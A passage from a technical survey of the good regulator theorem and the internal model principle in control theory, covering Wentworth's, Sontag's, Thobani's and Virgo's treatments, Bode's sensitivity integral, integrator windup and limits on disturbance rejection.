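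Conant and Ashby's theorem also has little in common with Francis and Wonham's. It contains no dynamics, and its regulator must receive information about the system's events each time, whereas a linear controller with an internal model needs no input once the error is zero. Conant and Ashby regard error feedback as an inferior method, while Francis and Wonham show that it is necessary. In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's error-driven reflex can warm its blood only after the blood has cooled, but sensors in its skin detect cold air in advance. They are right about the transient, but an integrator eventually removes the effect of a constant disturbance.

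### Wentworth's information bottleneck

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects mainly that Conant and Ashby's proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that a regulator that passes its input through unchanged counts as a model, even of a very complex system. The proof shows at most that an optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out the system's state and then acted on it, not that it does this internally.

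Wentworth's repair applies to a regulator that has only indirect data about the system and tries to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcome. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for the system's state, the same action is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on those probabilities. This result covers imperfect knowledge, but it still does not establish anything about the regulator's internal structure.

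To draw conclusions about a system's internal state, Wentworth splits the data into two batches and penalizes storage. For example, a gardener reads some instruments in the afternoon, writes a short note and forgets the readings. At dusk the gardener learns which plants are in the greenhouse and uses the note to decide whether to heat it. Heating incurs a loss of 1, and a frost without heating incurs a loss of L, so heating is worthwhile if the probability of frost is greater than 1/L.

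If L is always 4, the note needs only one bit, which records whether the probability of frost is above a quarter. But if L can be any number greater than 1, the gardener has to record the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities, the best decisions differ for some L. For example, when L is 4, heating is worthwhile at 0.3 but not at 0.2, so a note that didn't distinguish them would lead to a mistake. Nothing else about the readings is useful, so the shortest adequate note contains exactly the probability of frost, in any notation.

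In general, the stored information must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given the first batch of data. Four conditions lead to this conclusion:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions
- it has to keep information from one batch until a later one arrives
- it stores as little as it can without losing optimality
- the later batch can pose enough different problems that any difference in the probabilities matters for at least one of them

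Conant and Ashby's model is a function from events to actions, while Wentworth's is a stored state that encodes what the data imply about the world, which is closer to what people usually mean by a model. But Wentworth's conditions exclude many regulators. A regulator with plenty of memory can keep the raw readings, and a single bit can be enough if it always faces the same problem. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that for sequential decisions, a regulator may need a good estimate of the starting situation's value rather than a model of the environment. Wentworth was unsure whether the result for imperfect knowledge still holds if the regulator minimises entropy, as in Conant and Ashby's paper, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

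### Sontag's version and a swimming bacterium

Francis and Wonham's requirement of structural stability is hard to apply in biology. It presupposes a division into plant and controller, which an organism may not have, and an experimenter can hardly check that regulation survives every small change to one part of a cell. Sontag (2003) requires neither the division nor structural stability in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*.

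Another condition has to take their place, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no model. Sontag requires signal detection, meaning that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output, even though the output later returns to zero. Engineers usually want the opposite, since an ideal cruise control would hold the car's speed constant on every hill. But an organism often needs to notice a change before adapting to it.

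The loop with integral action shows how the argument works for linear systems. Its error obeyed x'' + 2x' + x = d', which in polynomial form is (s² + 2s + 1)x = sd. Suppose that someone knows this equation but not which part of the loop is the controller. Dividing s² + 2s + 1 by s gives s + 2 with remainder 1, so the equation can also take the form

(s + 2)x = d − (1/s)x

where 1/s means accumulation over time. The last term is an integrator whose only input is x. The relation between disturbance and error was enough to find it.

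The same division works for other linear systems. If the output tends to zero for every constant input, the polynomial that multiplies the input must have s as a factor, and the division produces an integrator. For sinusoidal inputs of frequency ω, the factor is s² + ω², and the division produces an oscillator. In a system that detects nothing, the polynomial is zero and the division is impossible. The theorem shows that the model is somewhere in the system, but not that it is in a part anyone would call the controller. Sontag also proves a nonlinear version, which requires the input signals to keep returning close to where they started, along with technical conditions he calls quite strong.

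The bacterium *Escherichia coli* provides the example. Receptors on its surface bind chemicals in the water, and their activity controls the motors that make it swim. When the concentration of a chemical jumps, the activity changes, but then it returns to its usual level even if the concentration stays high. Sontag takes a simple model of this from earlier work, in which r is the concentration of free receptors, b that of bound receptors, and u that of the chemical:

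r' = a₁ − a₂r + a₃b − a₄ru

b' = a₅ − a₆b + a₄ru

The a's are positive constants. The term a₄ru is the rate at which free receptors become bound, so it appears with opposite signs in the two equations. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall of activity below its usual level is

y = (a₁ + a₅) − (a₂r + (a₆ − a₃)b)

Adding the two equations cancels the binding term and leaves r' + b' = y. The total quantity of receptors, free and bound, therefore integrates the error. It grows while activity is too low, shrinks while activity is too high, and stops changing only when activity is back to normal. The bacterium can detect the chemical only because free and bound receptors contribute differently to activity. If a₂ equalled a₆ − a₃, binding would not affect activity.

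As Sontag points out, nobody needs the theorem once the equations are available, because the integrator is visible in them. The theorem is more useful when biologists want to know which of several candidate mechanisms could produce perfect adaptation. In this example, the internal model of a constant chemical concentration is an amount of protein. It contains no information about where the food is or where the bacterium is going.

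### The triviality objection

The putter example shows that Conant and Ashby's definition is too permissive. Thobani argues that Wonham's stricter definition is also too permissive. This matters because psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited both results as proof that intelligent behaviour needs internal models, by which they often mean models that can simulate possible futures.

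Thobani's first counterexample to Wonham's definition is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the height of the ground and its change from one step to the next, the plant is the frame, and the "controller" is the spring. At each step the change in height halves, and once it is below 0.1 it becomes zero, so the bicycle ends up on level ground at some height. The length of the spring corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground. On level ground neither changes, so the spring's current state determines its next state. Thobani shows that Wonham's other conditions also hold, even though the spring's length matches the ground's height only because the ground is pressing on the spring.

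An obvious repair is to require that the exosystem has no causal effect on the controller while the error is zero. Thobani's reply is a rock on a beach. High and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed for good. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a pattern of radioactive emissions that is different at every moment. The rock's place and clock state together determine the height of the current wave:

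| Rock's place | Wave at even times | Wave at odd times |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | high | low |
| Seabed | low | high |

We can group the rock's states into those that coincide with a high wave and those that coincide with a low wave. The rock then moves between the two groups exactly as the waves move between high and low, although no wave has touched it since the first. By Wonham's criteria, the rock contains an internal model of the waves.

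No one could forecast waves with this rock, because no one could tell which group its state belongs to without already knowing the wave or having an infinite list of clock states. Thobani concludes that a genuine model needs more than a matching. An agent must also be able to use the model's variables as predictions about the target system, and those predictions must help explain the agent's success.

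Grouping states can also make a match trivial by discarding detail. Any environment matches any controller perfectly if all the states of each are grouped into one. Detectability limits this because it rules out merging exosystem states that affect the controller differently. But in some cases, such as the heater that needs only one setting in all weathers, all exosystem states affect the controller in the same way, and the theorem guarantees only the trivial match.

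These objections are strong reasons not to use the abstract theorem as evidence about minds, but they are weaker against the linear theorem. In the linear theorem, the controller inside the loop receives only the error, so a spring that the ground is pressing on does not count as a controller with zero input. An observer also cannot create the model by regrouping states, because the controller's output must physically cancel the disturbance. The rock doesn't cancel anything, and Thobani says the argument does not depend on whether the rock does anything interesting. It is less clear whether an integrator meets Thobani's own standard. Its stored value guides the heater and amounts to a forecast that the disturbance will not change, but no other part of the system can use that forecast to compare possible actions.

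### Models as beliefs

Another way to assess Wonham's kind of model is to compare it with Bayesian filtering, which uses a clearly nontrivial model. In Bayesian filtering, a reasoner keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world. At each step it predicts the next distribution from its model of how the world changes, then corrects that prediction using a new observation. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every internal model in Wonham's sense can be interpreted as a simple filter of this kind, with sets of possible states in place of probabilities.

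Suppose the weather has four phases that need 1, 2, 1 and 2 units of heat. A controller that alternates between two settings regulates perfectly. Someone who sees it at setting 1 can infer that the weather is in phase 1 or 3, and one step later, at setting 2, that it is in phase 2 or 4. The sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} act as beliefs about the weather, and they change correctly from one step to the next. But the controller runs on its own and takes no input, so it works as a filter that predicts but never uses observations to narrow those beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues therefore treat Bayesian filtering as the more general notion of a model, with the control-theoretic one as a special case.

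Baltieri and colleagues also question what the controller is a model of. The feedback condition and perfect regulation are enough to show that the controller models the whole system in the long run, including the plant and the controller itself. To conclude that it models the environment alone, Wonham needs the assumption that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they call "hard to motivate in practice". In a stable linear loop this assumption holds automatically, because the loop's state converges to a function of the exosystem's state, x = Πw. But suppose the room has a window that may be stuck open or shut, and needs more heat if it is open. The same weather then requires different heater settings depending on the window, so the controller's state reflects both.

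Virgo and colleagues do not require the feedback condition, perfect regulation or structural stability. They start from an agent, an environment and a set of good joint states. They call the agent a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region R that the system never leaves once it is there. An observer can then credit the agent, in a given internal state, with the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with that internal state. Because the system never leaves R, these beliefs update consistently. After each action and observation, the agent's new belief includes every environment state that a perfect reasoner would still consider possible.

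For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees and off when it reaches 22, and that the temperature changes by less than one degree per step. One suitable region pairs "on" with temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 23. When the thermostat is on, an observer can then attribute to it the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, which is vague but always true.

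Under this definition, every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that narrow with each clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not advise designers to begin by building a model. They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which region R to use, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same device.

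This answers the triviality objection by conceding most of it. If even doorstops have models, then having one is no sign of intelligence, and the informative question is how much the attributed beliefs depend on what happens inside the agent. Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of this dependence and say that much remains to be worked out.

### What one may infer

A controller that contains an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense can generate certain signals on its own. A physical test for this is to hold the controller's error input at zero and see whether its correction continues. An integrator holds its last output, and an oscillator keeps oscillating at its own frequency. A proportional controller's output drops to zero at once, and the bicycle's spring returns to its natural length when lifted off the ground.

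A controller can have this ability without any information about what caused the disturbance. In the earlier example, where the heater weakened to 80 per cent of its strength, the integrator settled at 1.25 although the disturbance was 1. It would have settled at the same value with a healthy heater and a disturbance of 1.25. The integrator stores only the correction the plant needs, and nothing in the controller distinguishes a weak heater from a cold day.

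It also does not imply planning. Thobani quotes neuroscientists who say an internal model lets an organism consider the consequences of an action before committing to it. That requires a model of how the plant responds to different inputs and a way to compare the results. The linear theorem provides neither, since the controller copies the exosystem's dynamics and not the plant's. "World models" in artificial intelligence are also meant to capture hidden properties of the environment, and a proof that a system contains an integrator is not evidence that it has a world model. Describing a controller in terms of beliefs may still be useful, but the theorem does not require the controller to have a part that holds them.

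A system can have an internal model even if no separate component looks like one. In *E. coli*, the internal model is the sum of two concentrations, neither of which is an integrator by itself.

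## What a disturbance outside the model does

If a controller's internal model cannot generate a persistent disturbance, some error remains, but the theorem does not give its size. For the example plant x' = −x + u + d, the error is easy to calculate and often moderate, although a controller with the wrong model can do worse than one with no model.

### Three controllers for one plant

Time is in seconds and frequency in radians per second, so a sinusoid of frequency 1 repeats about every 6.3 seconds. The proportional controller is u = −x. The integral controller is u = −x − z, with z' = x. A third controller replaces the integrator with an oscillator, giving u = −x − y, where y'' + y = x'. When the error is zero, y'' + y = 0, so the oscillator is the internal model for sinusoids of frequency 1.

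With s standing for the rate of change, as in the earlier proof, x equals d multiplied by

1/(s + 2) under proportional control,

s/(s + 1)² under integral control,

(s² + 1)/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 2) under oscillator control.

All three loops are stable. For a sinusoid of frequency ω, replacing s by iω (where i = √−1) and taking the magnitude gives the amplitude of x per unit of disturbance. Under integral control, that amplitude is ω/(1 + ω²). The table gives the long-run error, which for sinusoids is the amplitude.

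| Disturbance | No control | Proportional | Integral | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, d = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ramp, d = t | grows like t | grows like t/2 | 1 | grows like t/2 |
| Sinusoid, frequency 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sinusoid, frequency 1 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sinusoid, frequency 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Sinusoid, frequency 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

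The integrator can't generate a ramp by itself, but it keeps the error from growing. To cancel d = t, z must rise by 1 every second, and since z' = x, x must stay at 1. If the disturbance's slope also keeps rising, as with d = t²/2, the error grows without limit.

Integral action reduces the error from slow sinusoids but increases it for any frequency above about 0.71. The reason is visible if the loop's equation is written for a single frequency:

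(2 + i(ω − 1/ω)) x = d

The 2 combines the plant's own drift towards zero with the proportional push. The ω comes from the plant's sluggishness, which limits the swing because a sluggish plant can't follow a fast disturbance. The −1/ω comes from the integrator, whose push lags the error by a quarter of a cycle and so works against that sluggishness. At frequency 1 the two terms cancel, and x swings by 0.5. The oscillator has the same effect at a frequency of √2, or about 1.41, so it does worse there than proportional control.

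Because the loops are linear, the effects of several disturbances add. If a constant and a sinusoid of frequency 1 arrive together, the integrator still removes the constant and leaves only the sinusoid's contribution of 0.5. The sinusoid can't make the loop unstable, since stability depends on the plant and the controller, not on the disturbance d.

### Errors in the assumed frequency

The error grows gradually as the real frequency moves away from the modelled one. With the oscillator set to frequency 1, a unit sinusoid leaves an error of about 0.02 at 1.01, 0.11 at 1.05 and 0.22 at 1.1. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021) similarly proves that, for a class of nonlinear plants, the long-run error has a bound proportional to the largest mismatch between the internal model and the process it should copy.

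In *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021) simulated a nonlinear plant under a disturbance that repeats once per second. Their controller combined proportional feedback, an integrator and up to four oscillators tuned to the assumed frequency and its multiples. Proportional feedback alone left a peak error of 1.26, and adding the integrator reduced it to 0.31. The table shows the peak error with oscillators added.

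| Assumed frequency | One oscillator | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 1% too low | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 5% too low | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 62% too high | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

A fourth oscillator at the exact frequency reduced the error to 0.00000003. With a frequency 1 per cent too low, the third oscillator contributed nothing, because a mismatch in the basic frequency doubles at its second multiple and triples at its third. But even the badly wrong model did slightly better than the integrator alone. Measurement noise reduced the benefit of knowing the frequency exactly. With noise, three oscillators left a peak error of 0.17 at the exact frequency and 0.23 at the frequency 1 per cent too low.

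Integral action avoids this problem because its model, z' = 0, has no parameter to get wrong. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for integral action's success in industry. Other models need calibration, and the paper draws the general lesson from the literature that a small error requires small uncertainty, stronger feedback or more parameters to calibrate.

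A change in the plant can also create a disturbance outside the model. If a plant starts to respond to the square of a signal, a sinusoid of frequency 1 produces a component of frequency 2 that the exosystem never generated. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) shows that if the loop still settles into a motion with the expected period after such a change, a suitable linear internal model still removes the average error and every error harmonic included in the model, but not necessarily the other harmonics.

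### Bode's sensitivity integral

The oscillator's gain at frequency 1 and its loss at 1.41 are connected by a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. It concerns the sensitivity function S, which is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance's effect at each frequency. At frequency 1.41, for example, proportional control reduces the swing from 0.58 to 0.41, so the size of S is 0.71. In the notation of the earlier proof,

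S = D·Dc / (D·Dc + N·Nc)

An internal model puts the factor G into Dc, which makes S zero at the exosystem's frequencies. Bode's law limits what S can do at all the other frequencies. The logarithm of |S| is negative where feedback reduces the disturbance's effect and positive where feedback increases it. For each of the three loops above, the total area under that logarithm is

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = −π/2, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity.

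Under integral control, S is s/(s + 1), and the area is −½ ∫ ln(1 + 1/ω²) dω, which equals −π/2. Since the total is the same for all three controllers, one can do better than another at some frequencies only by doing worse at others. The oscillator reduces the error to zero at frequency 1, but the logarithm of the error is very negative only in a narrow band, so slightly worse performance over a wide range above 1.22 is enough to offset it.

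The general formula uses the open-loop response L = N·Nc/(D·Dc), which describes how a signal changes on one trip around the loop, apart from its sign:

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · (sum of the real parts of L's unstable roots) − (π/2) · (limit of sL(s) as s grows)

The unstable roots are the roots of D·Dc with a positive real part, so the integrator's root at zero and the oscillator's roots at ±i don't count. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) gives the conditions for the formula. The loop must be linear, with constant coefficients and a stable sensitivity function, and L must be a ratio of polynomials. The denominator of L must also have a higher degree than the numerator, or the limit is infinite. In all three example loops, the limit is 1 and there are no unstable roots, so the formula gives −π/2.

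*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) rewrites the formula in terms of speed. If the open loop has no unstable roots, the area is π/2 times the change in the sum of the roots when the loop is closed. Each of the example controllers moves that sum from −1 to −2. Making the loop faster therefore makes the area more negative, and a proportional gain of k gives −πk/2.

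Real hardware usually removes this advantage. Suppose the heater takes about a tenth of a second to respond, so L under integral control is 1/(s(0.1s + 1)) instead of 1/s. L then falls off with the square of the frequency, so the limit is zero and so is the total area. Every reduction now requires equal amplification at other frequencies, measured on the logarithmic scale. In this loop, feedback makes disturbances worse at all frequencies above about 2.2 radians per second, by up to 7 per cent. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it elsewhere.

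Stein (2003), in the published version of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, explains that real sensors, structures and actuators become unpredictable above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification must fit below that limit. A designer could in principle spread it so thinly over high frequencies that it hardly mattered, but this rarely works because the loop would have to behave exactly as designed over a huge range of frequencies.

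Unstable plants make matters worse by adding a positive amount to the total. Stein applied the law to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings whose nose, without active control, diverged at a rate of up to 6 per second. For a simplified sensitivity curve, the smallest possible peak is

exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωa)

where p is the unstable root, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the designer wants good performance, and Ωa is the available bandwidth. With values of 6, 3 and 40, the peak is about 1.7, so no controller could both perform well at low frequencies and avoid amplifying some disturbances by about 70 per cent. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, confirmed Stein's general conclusion but questioned the figure of 40, since the aircraft's first structural vibrations began near 70. Even so, detailed models of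 its primary and backup controls in the most unstable condition Grauer examined had peaks of 2.7 and 2.0.

Repetitive control shows the same trade-off. It stores one period of past signals and uses them to cancel the next, so it contains a model of every signal with the assumed period τ. Han, Spanjer and Hakvoort (2026), in *Multi-Period Repetitive Control Design in a Time Delay Framework*, show that repetitive control without filtering multiplies the disturbance by 1 − e^(−sτ). The size of this factor is zero at every multiple of the basic frequency, 1/τ, and 2 midway between multiples. If the disturbance's real basic frequency is 1 per cent higher than assumed, the factor is 0.06 at that frequency and 0.62 at its tenth multiple. Applying the factor twice reduces these values to 0.004 and 0.38, but raises the value midway between multiples from 2 to 4.

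The standard formula does not cover loops with time delays, because their L is not a ratio of polynomials. Muramatsu extended the law to one such design, which rejects wide bands around each multiple without amplifying the frequencies between them. The trade-off still applies to this design. Its total area is negative, as in the three example loops, and becomes more negative as the bandwidth increases. When Muramatsu set the bandwidth too low, the loop again amplified some frequencies, even though the total area was still negative.

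### Events that end

Bode's law and the table describe disturbances that never end. Suppose instead that d is 1 for one second and then returns to zero. Under proportional control, x rises to 0.5(1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.43, by the end of the pulse. It then falls by a factor of e² every second and is below 0.01 two seconds later, although the controller contains no model of the pulse.

An internal model can slow the recovery. Under integral control, the peak is lower, at 0.37, but the integrator is still correcting for the disturbance when the pulse ends, which drives x down to −0.13 about 1.6 seconds later. Some undershoot is inevitable because z, the accumulated error, has to return to zero, so the positive and negative errors must cancel over time. The oscillator loop rings for longer, and its swings take about 4.4 seconds to shrink by a factor of e.

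Integral control does worst when the disturbance reverses. If d has been −1 for a long time, the integrator has settled at −1. When d jumps to +1, the stored correction pushes the same way as the new disturbance, and x reaches 0.74. Under proportional control, no disturbance between −1 and 1 can push x beyond 0.5 if the loop starts at rest. A designer who knows only these bounds on the disturbance, and cares only about the largest error, should therefore choose proportional control.

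### Limits in the plant and the actuator

In a linear loop, a pulse ten times larger produces an error ten times larger, which dies away at the same rate. A one-off disturbance does lasting harm only when it pushes the system to a limit that the linear equations leave out.

One such limit is the actuator's maximum output. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1, and d = 1.5 for ten seconds. The integral controller can generate the constant it needs, but the actuator can't deliver it, so x settles at 0.5. Meanwhile the integrator keeps accumulating error and reaches almost 5. After the disturbance ends, the controller keeps the actuator at its limit for another 4.5 seconds, driving x to about −0.98, and the error takes about ten seconds in all to fall below 0.02. Engineers call this integrator windup. The proportional controller has a larger error during the disturbance, 0.75, but recovers within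 two seconds. A common remedy for windup is to stop the integrator accumulating while the actuator is at its limit.

The example plant recovers from windup because it drifts back to zero by itself. An unstable plant may not recover at all. One example is x' = x + u + d, with the same limits on u and a controller that sets u = −2x as far as those limits allow. If x ever exceeds 1, even the strongest correction is too weak to bring it back. A one-second pulse of size 1.2 pushes x to 0.91, and the loop recovers. A pulse of size 1.3 pushes x to 1.04, and x keeps growing after the disturbance ends. The threshold is a pulse size of about 1.27. A controller that pushed at full strength from the first instant would raise the threshold to 1.58, the highest any controller could achieve without advance warning.

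Stein points out that with bounded control, a loop around an unstable plant is only locally stable, so a large enough disturbance will push it beyond recovery. A limit on the actuator's speed has the same effect as a limit on its output. A prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed while landing in 1989, and a second Gripen crashed in 1993. Stein reports that unstable oscillations with saturated actuators caused the first crash and that the second had similar causes.

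Stein also interprets the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in this way. At low power, more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The operators had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30, and had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. They then cut the steam to a turbine for a planned test. The controller inserted its available rods as fast as it could, but they were too few and too slow, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated level. Cutting the steam was an ordinary operation, but it was disastrous because the reactor was already close to the point of no return.

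A disturbance can also permanently damage a stable plant by breaking part of it. Suppose a component of the example plant fails when x exceeds 0.4. The one-second pulse then destroys the component under proportional control, where x peaks at 0.43, but not under integral control, where x peaks at 0.37. Structural stability doesn't protect against this, because a broken component may not be a small change in the plant.

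### Which events defeat a fixed controller

Any persistent disturbance, however small, prevents exact regulation if the internal model can't generate it and the plant doesn't happen to block it. A one-off event does so only if it pushes the system past a limit.

If the requirement is instead an error of at most 0.1, the disturbance's size matters as well as its type. The oscillator controller fails against a sinusoid of frequency 1.1 and amplitude 1, which leaves an error of 0.22, but passes if the amplitude is 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.09. Against the one-second pulse, all three controllers fail if the tolerance applies at every moment but pass if it applies only in the long run.

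A designer may also care about something other than the size of the error. *Event Disturbance Rejection* (Cecconi, Bin and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same plant as this section and a sinusoidal disturbance of frequency 1, then replaces the plant, exosystem and controller with simple models of neurons. The disturbance becomes a train of voltage spikes, and the controller's task is to stop these from triggering spikes in the plant. When the controller's parameters matched the exosystem's, the plant's voltage settled at zero. When they didn't match, a persistent error remained, but it was too small to trigger a spike, so the controller succeeded at its task without achieving exact regulation.

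## Whether any controller can reject every disturbance

Neither a very large internal model nor a controller that learns entirely solves the problem of unmodelled disturbances. For some simple plants, no smooth controller with a finite number of state variables can keep the error at zero under every small nonlinear change in the plant. If a disturbance acts before the controller can respond, then for any controller, including one that learns, some disturbance keeps the error large for ever.

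### Harmonics from a distorted sinusoid

As the previous section mentioned, a nonlinear plant can turn a sinusoid into harmonics, which are sinusoids at multiples of its frequency. The cube of a sine shows how:

sin³ t = ¾ sin t − ¼ sin 3t

Suppose the disturbance sin t reaches the plant through a slightly nonlinear part, such as a spring that stiffens as it stretches, and arrives as sin t + 0.1 sin³ t. This equals 1.075 sin t − 0.025 sin 3t. The oscillator controller of the previous section cancels the first term but can't generate the second, which leaves an error of amplitude 0.008. This error comes from the change in the plant, since the exosystem is exactly as the designer assumed.

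If the designer knows the highest power in the polynomial for the required input, a larger internal model solves the problem. Bin and colleagues credit this idea to Jie Huang and C.-F. Lin, who realised that the long-run error in a nonlinear plant is a nonlinear function of the outside signals. If the required input is a polynomial of degree k in the state of a sinusoidal exosystem, it contains at most a constant and the first k harmonics. A cubic therefore needs an integrator and three oscillators, a total of seven state variables, for each regulated output.

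### The dimension argument

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, by Michelangelo Bin, Daniele Astolfi and Lorenzo Marconi, examines what happens when nobody knows the highest power. Their example plant is

w₁' = w₂, w₂' = −w₁

x' = w₁ + u

The exosystem starts at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so w₁ = sin t and w₂ = cos t. The task is to bring x to zero. A linear controller with one oscillator does this, and still does it after any small linear change in the plant. Now let the plant become

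x' = w₁ + q(w) + u

where q is any continuous function whose size stays below some small limit ε. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi prove that no controller with finitely many state variables and smooth (continuously differentiable) equations can bring x to zero for every such q, however small ε is.

The proof starts from what the controller must do once the error is zero. If x stays at zero, x' is also zero, and the plant's equation gives u = −w₁ − q(w). The controller measures only x, so it must generate this signal while its input is zero.

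Small distortions can contain any harmonics, because sin nt and cos nt are polynomials in sin t and cos t. For example, sin 2t = 2 sin t cos t, so choosing q(w) = 0.002w₁w₂ adds 0.001 sin 2t to the disturbance. Any sum of a constant and the first N harmonics is therefore a permissible distortion if its coefficients are small enough. Such a sum has 2N + 1 coefficients that can vary independently, one for the constant and two for each harmonic (sine and cosine).

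A controller with no input follows a single path from each starting state. If it has n state variables, their n starting values determine its entire output, and the 2N + 1 coefficients of that output depend smoothly on those values. By the Morse–Sard theorem, a smooth function of n numbers cannot fill a region with more than n dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. So if n is less than 2N + 1, some small distortion requires a signal that the controller cannot produce.

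Since N can be any number, no controller with finitely many state variables can reject every distortion. A controller with ten state variables fails against some arbitrarily small distortion made of five harmonics, and one with a thousand fails against some distortion made of 500. The published proof also includes the exosystem's two variables in the count, which loosens the bound slightly but doesn't change the conclusion.

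The theorem shows only that no controller chosen in advance works for every small distortion. A designer who learned which five harmonics were present could still add oscillators for them and regulate exactly.

### Which changes in the plant cause the trouble

If the plant stays linear, the results of Francis, Wonham and Davison still hold. If the plant's equations are polynomials of a fixed degree and only their coefficients change, a finite linear model can achieve exact regulation, according to Bin, Astolfi and Marconi. Integral action is even more robust, because a constant signal stays constant when a nonlinearity distorts it. An integrator can therefore handle small nonlinear changes of any shape, as long as the loop keeps a stable equilibrium.

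The controller fails because the distortions q have an unlimited number of independent shapes, not because they can be steep. The theorem allows every q that is small in value, including steep ripples, but the proof uses only polynomials with small coefficients. Their slopes can be as small as one likes, so the same proof works if the slopes have to be small too.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the error has to be exactly zero. In the cubic example, a distortion of up to 10 per cent left an error of less than 1 per cent of the original disturbance.

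### A disturbance that matches the controller's sign

A different argument puts a floor under the size of the error. It uses a plant that moves in discrete steps:

x(t+1) = u(t) + d(t)

The error is x, and d is always +1 or −1. The controller may use every measurement up to x(t) when it chooses u(t), but it does not know d(t). Now choose d(t) = +1 whenever u(t) is zero or positive, and d(t) = −1 whenever u(t) is negative. The disturbance then always pushes the same way as the controller, so

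|x(t+1)| = |u(t)| + 1

The error is at least 1 at every step. A controller that does nothing has an error of exactly 1 against any sequence of +1s and −1s, so no controller has a better worst case than one that does nothing.

The argument assumes that the controller can't see the future, that the disturbance takes full effect before the controller can respond, and that any sequence of signs is possible. If the controller follows a deterministic rule, anyone who knows the rule can work out its actions in advance and write down the whole sequence of disturbances before the first step, so the argument doesn't need an opponent who watches the controller.

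For simple controllers, the sequences are also simple. In the table, each controller starts with u = 0.

| Controller | Sequence that defeats it | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| No action: u(t) = 0 | +1, +1, +1, +1, … | 1 |
| Integral action: u(t) = u(t−1) − x(t) | +1, −1, +1, −1, … | 1, then 2 from the second step |
| Two-step memory: u(t) = u(t−2) − x(t−1) | +1, +1, −1, −1, … | 1, then 2 from the third step |

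Integral action would remove the constant sequence after one step, and the two-step memory would remove the alternating sequence after two steps. A four-step memory would remove the last sequence in the table, but there is another sequence it could not remove.

### Coin flips

A controller that makes random choices can avoid a sequence written for it in advance, because nobody can predict its signs. It can't avoid the floor on the error. Suppose that a fair coin decides each d(t). The toss is independent of everything the controller knows, so the average of u(t)d(t) is zero, and

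average of x(t+1)² = average of u(t)² + 1

The mean squared error is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the controller does nothing. Past tosses don't help, however many there are, because they contain no information about the next one.

Most disturbances are partly predictable. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, derive a floor for these as well:

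root-mean-square error ≥ 2^h / √(2πe)

Here h is the conditional entropy of the present disturbance given all earlier ones, meaning the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the present disturbance for someone who knows the whole past. The formula applies only to disturbances with a continuous range of values, so it doesn't cover the coin flips in the calculation above.

For example, suppose each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without control, the root-mean-square error in the discrete plant is about 2.3. The controller can calculate the previous disturbance as x(t) − u(t−1) and cancel 0.9 times that amount, which reduces the error to 1. The formula's lower bound is also 1, so no controller can reduce the error further.

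Fang and Zhu emphasise that their lower bound holds for any control rule, including those that use deep learning or reinforcement learning. The plant can raise the bound further. For linear plants, *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) gives bounds that also depend on the plant's unstable roots or certain zeros.

### The limits of universal prediction

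In the discrete plant, the best choice of u(t) is minus the controller's forecast of d(t), so control amounts to predicting the disturbance. Philosophers and computer scientists had already studied whether one method could learn to predict everything.

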